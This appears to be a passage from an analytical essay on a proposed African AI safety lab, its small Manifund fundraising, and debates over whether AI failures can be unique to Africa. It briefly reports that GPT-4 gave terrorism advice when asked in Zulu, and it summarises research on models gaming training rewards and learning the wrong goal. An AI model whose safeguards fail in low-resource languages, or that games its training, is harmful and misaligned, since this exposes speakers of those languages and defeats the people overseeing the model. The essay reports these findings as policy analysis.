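There is good evidence that local data makes models more capable. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) trained a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on text in African languages and tested its translations in 31 of them. The original model could barely translate. After training, it scored 46.8 in Twi to Google Translate's 31.5, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. In Kinyarwanda it did much worse than Google Translate, scoring 24.7 to 70.3.

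But a model can be fluent in a language without knowing much about the country where it is spoken. Afolabi and colleagues tested N-ATLaS, which its developers trained on about 200,000 examples of instructions in each of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. The developers' own raters judged its Igbo better than its Yoruba. On the Nigerian statistics, it scored 6% in Igbo, its lowest score in the five languages. N-ATLaS is a small model and its developers did not train it to recite statistics, so this is weak evidence against Kgomo. Still, if a model learns so few facts about a country from 200,000 examples in one of its languages, it would be unwise to assume that it learns the country's norms from them.

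A dataset's content probably matters more than its origin. Recordings of Ghanaians reading translated news would help a model understand Ghanaian speech but teach it very little about how Ghanaians think a family should settle a quarrel. Conversations in which Ghanaians advise each other might teach it a good deal about that.

A fairly cheap experiment could test Kgomo's claim about norms. Researchers could train one copy of a small open model on text that Ghanaians wrote and another on the same amount of text translated from English, then ask both Afrobarometer's questions. If the first copy's answers were clearly closer to those of people in Ghana, the result would directly support the claim.

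## African researchers in AI safety, and how funders responded

Kgomo's third claim is that AI safety has too few researchers in Africa. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa is among those that agree, writing that much of the research still happens in a few American and European institutions. Kgomo set out a plan to address the shortage in the 2023 proposal on Manifund.

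### What the lab would do

Kgomo and three colleagues asked for $120,000 to start a lab in Africa. It would teach AI safety scholars the basics and recent research, and help them with their careers. It would also build "indigenous interpretable models", meaning models for African needs whose workings people can understand. Finally, it would write policy proposals and study AI's effects on African economies, including which work AI could automate.

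The technical plans are the hardest to follow. The team wanted to adapt mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its answers, to African models and data. Their reason was that African datasets are often small and noisy. But a model trained on Hausa text has the same kind of internal parts as one trained on English, so most existing techniques should work on both. A better reason would be that a safeguard may catch a dangerous request in English but miss it in Hausa, and interpretability might show why.

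The proposal lists salaries, research costs, equipment, conferences and publicity, but doesn't divide the $120,000 among them or say how many scholars the lab would train. It also doesn't mention a common worry among AI safety donors, that people who receive such training may go on to make AI more powerful. The only possible harm it names is that someone could use the lab's findings to identify people who suffer discrimination and make their situation worse.

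Kgomo also thinks existing career support neglects people in Africa. In an undated EA Forum comment from the Jonas K account, Kgomo writes that effective altruism should support Africa through programmes as well as donations. Kgomo gives the example of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good, and describes it as "tailored for someone in the Global North". Kgomo asks what 80,000 Hours would look like if the aim were to end unemployment in Southern Africa.

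80,000 Hours has a different aim, and even a version designed for Johannesburg would find work for very few of the unemployed. But the narrower complaint is reasonable, because advice to take a job in London or San Francisco is of little use to a graduate in Lusaka who can't get a visa.

### What donors gave and said

In 2023, Manifund launched a programme to give away about $2 million in six months. It relied on regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor and choose which projects to fund. According to its Manifund page, Kgomo's proposal had raised $2,450 by January 2025, about 2% of its goal.

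Manifund first set a $1,000 minimum for the project and cancelled the initial offers when they fell short. After talking to Kgomo, Rachel Weinberg of Manifund reopened the proposal and lowered the minimum to $500. One donor, Vincent Weisser, gave $400 and said it was "awesome to see this initiative".

Shortly before the proposal was due to close, Kgomo asked several other people for their thoughts. Joel Becker, who became a regrantor that year and, according to *Regranting in 2026*, later joined the AI testing organisation METR, replied that others were better placed to evaluate the project and that Becker's own strength was a wide professional network. Kgomo thanked Becker for introductions to people in that network. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who focused on biosecurity and policy, also declined for lack of expertise. Neither criticised the project. In 2024 Ryan Kidd asked whether the lab had made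 any progress, and Kgomo posted the update on the institute's programmes.

Most funders who could have paid for the lab wrote nothing, so the thread doesn't show that they considered it and found it poor. The vague budget may have put some of them off. The two refusals show a weakness of regranting, since a project may get nothing if nobody with a budget knows enough to judge it. A new group in Africa is more likely to have this problem than one whose founders already know the regrantors. Kgomo also mentioned two people who had made grants to the team before Manifund, so the $2,450 may not be all the money it received.

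### The exchange with Anton Makiievskyi

Only one commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, discussed the substance of the plan. *Manifund What We're Funding Weeks 2-4* introduces Makiievskyi as a Manifund volunteer and former poker player who now earns money to give it away. Makiievskyi thought that only one of the lab's goals, training AI safety scholars, might have a significant impact, and only if the lab found people who could contribute to "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work to stop AI from killing everyone. Makiievskyi doubted that a lab was the most efficient way to find them, and thought that scholarships or targeted outreach would probably work better.

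Kgomo agreed that training was the project's main part and wanted to start a broader search for talent. Kgomo said the team had so far done outreach and community building, which took less effort than launching a lab. Kgomo defended the grassroots approach by citing Masakhane, Cohere For AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, and named disparities, bias and s-risk as problems for the institute's technical research to address.

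Kgomo and Makiievskyi were closer on training than it first appears from their exchange, but they still disagreed about which risks matter most and whether a local institution is a better investment than scholarships. A funder could side with Makiievskyi on risks and Kgomo on institutions by funding a lab in Nairobi that works only on preventing human extinction.

### Failures "unique to Africa"

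In his reply, Kgomo also said that the team had seen "different failure modes" that were "unique to Africa", but he gave no examples. The phrase could refer to difficulties African researchers face or to faults in AI systems. If he meant faults in AI systems, two later papers are relevant.

The more direct is by Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. They asked whether misalignment could arise in Africa in a way that it could not elsewhere. They looked at three possible sources:

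- **The training process.** Training rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, and the model may find a way to raise its score without doing what its makers wanted. The mathematics is the same in Lagos and London.
- **The model's design.** African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else. A model may learn the wrong goal because that goal happened to match the right one during training, and this too can happen anywhere.
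- **The data.** African data does differ from Western data. But Ireri and colleagues see both as samples of the same broad range of human behaviour, so a model that goes wrong on African data has a general fault that unfamiliar conditions brought out.

They concluded that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to create new ones. The argument about data is a little too simple, because it would also imply that no place could have a failure of its own. A clinic in Kano has more reason to care whether anyone tested the system under local conditions than whether its fault is universal.

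Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), who thank Kgomo for comments on their text, give one example in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. Safeguards worked less well in languages with little data, including those from outside Africa. The danger was not limited to Africa either, since an attacker anywhere could have used a translation program to write in Zulu.

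African conditions can also make the same failure more harmful. Ireri and colleagues cite figures showing that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization's threshold for universal health coverage is 4.45. A wrong recommendation is more dangerous when staff are this scarce, because a clinic may have no second nurse to notice it. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

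AI companies' definitions of disaster could exclude one that ruined an African economy without killing many people. Anthropic and OpenAI both count thousands of deaths as a disaster, but they have set the economic threshold for the worst risks at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues point out that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output and 150% of Kenya's. They propose a threshold of 5% of a country's output, or about $6.5 billion for Kenya.

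The other paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), describes harms that have already reached Africa, including altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Kenya and Ghana also earn money by handling customer service for foreign companies, which chatbots may soon do more cheaply. Segun and colleagues call this risk profile "distinctive", but voters, relatives and call-centre workers in many other countries face the same threats. They themselves write that the risks of the most advanced models are universal, though their effects will be unequal.

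The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "unique", that some failures will appear first or do more damage in Africa, and that tests designed elsewhere may miss them. Both papers come from people close to Kgomo, which makes this conclusion more convincing. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote both, was an adviser on the Manifund proposal, and Joanna Wiaterek, who co-wrote the African agenda, gave the Equiano Institute as her affiliation.

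### Which risks matter most

Makiievskyi doesn't explain in the comment why extinction should come first. The usual argument is that if AI killed everyone, it would kill everyone in Africa too, and no improvement in the fairness of lending software could make up for that. A donor who thinks extinction is likely enough will judge a project mainly by whether it reduces that risk. Kgomo doesn't explain in the proposal how the research would do so.

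Other writers have since argued that the field's view of risk is too narrow, though not in response to Kgomo or Makiievskyi. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, such as a system's ability to deceive people or help make weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses the system and where. A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still make harmful mistakes when it is used. For example, a credit-scoring program may reject street traders because they have no payslips. According to a United Nations scientific panel that Orembo cites, machines have mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

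Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but also calls deployment risks "existential", meaning that they slowly destroy people's livelihoods. Makiievskyi could agree that this is terrible but reply that it is a different subject from the end of humanity.

Oladimeji (2026) tries to connect the two in *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*. Oladimeji leads AI safety work in Nigeria and writes that people usually react to this with a polite pause, as if unsure that it counts. Oladimeji argues that catastrophe could come from a gradual loss of human oversight, and that this is especially likely where regulators are weak and governments already use AI for surveillance.

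The replies were friendly, and one recommended groups already doing such work, including the ILINA Program, where several of Ireri's co-authors are based. Oladimeji answered that the work exists but is hard for outsiders to see. In another exchange, Oladimeji wrote that existential risk sounds abstract and Western to Nigerian officials, while the fear of losing jobs and data to foreign companies gets their attention immediately.

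The weakest part of Oladimeji's argument is the step from poor oversight in Nigeria to a global catastrophe. American and Chinese companies build the most powerful models, so a regulator in Abuja has little influence over whether those models stay under human control. The argument works better for misuse. Ireri and colleagues give the example of someone using AI to design a toxic agent in a country with little oversight and an overstretched health service. If the agent were infectious, it could spread far beyond that country.

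In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, Usman (2026) describes translating an AI safety poster for schools in northern Nigeria. Usman could not find a Hausa word for "prompt", the instruction a person gives to an AI system, and needed a whole sentence for "deepfake". In 2023, Ashura Batungwanayo and Hayley Martin warned that talk of existential risk can make poverty, health and education seem less urgent. Usman takes this objection seriously and answers that the lack of safeguards in Hausa is both an immediate and a long-term problem.

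This is persuasive for safeguards against misuse, because a safeguard that fails in Hausa exposes Hausa speakers now and lets attackers bypass it later. But Usman's statement that no one tests models for such weaknesses in Hausa is no longer true. About a fifth of the misuse tests that GSMA and Zindi published in July 2026 are in Hausa.

Even so, more African influence might not produce the priorities that Makiievskyi wanted. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African AI policy on safety is "focused overwhelmingly on near-term concerns". If African governments had more say, the field might spend more on fraud and discrimination and less on preventing extinction. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on how likely extinction is, which Kgomo's texts do not address.

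### A local lab or scholarships

Whether to fund a lab or scholarships depends on what the researchers are meant to do. A scholarship to an established group is probably the better investment if the aim is to add one more good person to research on controlling advanced AI, since that work is much the same everywhere and experienced supervisors are scarce. But learning what happens when a chatbot advises patients in a clinic with frequent power cuts requires researchers on site, and a scholar who moves to Oxford may stay there.

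A fellowship in Cape Town shows that funders will pay for AI safety training in Africa. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, ten fellows spent three months there in 2026 working on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme and accepted about one applicant in a hundred. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. Claude Formanek, a member of Kgomo's 2023 team, was one of the research managers.

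The fellowship is weak evidence that a local institution finds African talent. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Six of those countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from Africa. The programme shows that Cape Town can attract researchers from around the world, which is useful for the city but is not what Kgomo proposed.

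Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports that AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and won $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute. Together that is about a hundred times what Kgomo's lab raised on Manifund. So an African location does not by itself put these funders off. Perhaps they preferred a programme with a fixed length, well-known mentors and subjects they already cared about, or they had become more interested in Africa since 2023.

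Makiievskyi's preference for outreach also has some support. In November 2024, 24 people attended Condor Camp South Africa, a short programme meant to interest them in AI safety. The organisers reported on Manifund that a third of the participants applied for entry-level positions and that all of them passed the first screening, although only about two got further. Participants also started AI safety groups at two South African universities. The numbers are small and self-reported, but they suggest that outreach can help create local institutions as well as compete with them.

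Many more people want training than can get it. Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* describes a volunteer group that received more than 150 applications in 2025 and accepted 40 people, 22 of whom finished. The founders paid for everything. As of late January 2026, their request for up to $5,000 had raised nothing, and several of the learners' projects were waiting for money and supervision. The group is the closest comparison to Kgomo's early institute, and its experience suggests that volunteers can introduce people to the field cheaply but struggle to support their research afterwards.

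This also limits Kgomo's comparison with Masakhane, because a volunteer who speaks Yoruba can help build a dataset from home, but some safety research needs expensive equipment. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a computer for running medium-sized open models costs $4,500 to $9,000, and hardware for the largest ones at least $40,000. The $2,450 would have paid for some tests through a company's online service, but not for the cheapest of these computers or a year's salary.

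A university can share such costs, and the University of Cape Town now does some of what Kgomo wanted a lab to do. In September 2025 it opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub will do research, train people and try to influence policy, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Segun and colleagues had called for a larger institute that would test AI systems for the whole continent. They cited an index that found evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though its data end in November 2023. Orembo also favours a shared institute, because most of Africa's 54 countries could not afford their own.

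Ireri and colleagues also suggest a cheaper way to use local knowledge. AI specialists, wherever they live, would estimate what a model can do, and African health officials and conflict analysts would estimate what would happen if someone used it in Africa. The local experts would not need to retrain as AI safety researchers. But Western specialists would still make most of the technical judgments, and Kgomo wanted Africans to make those too.
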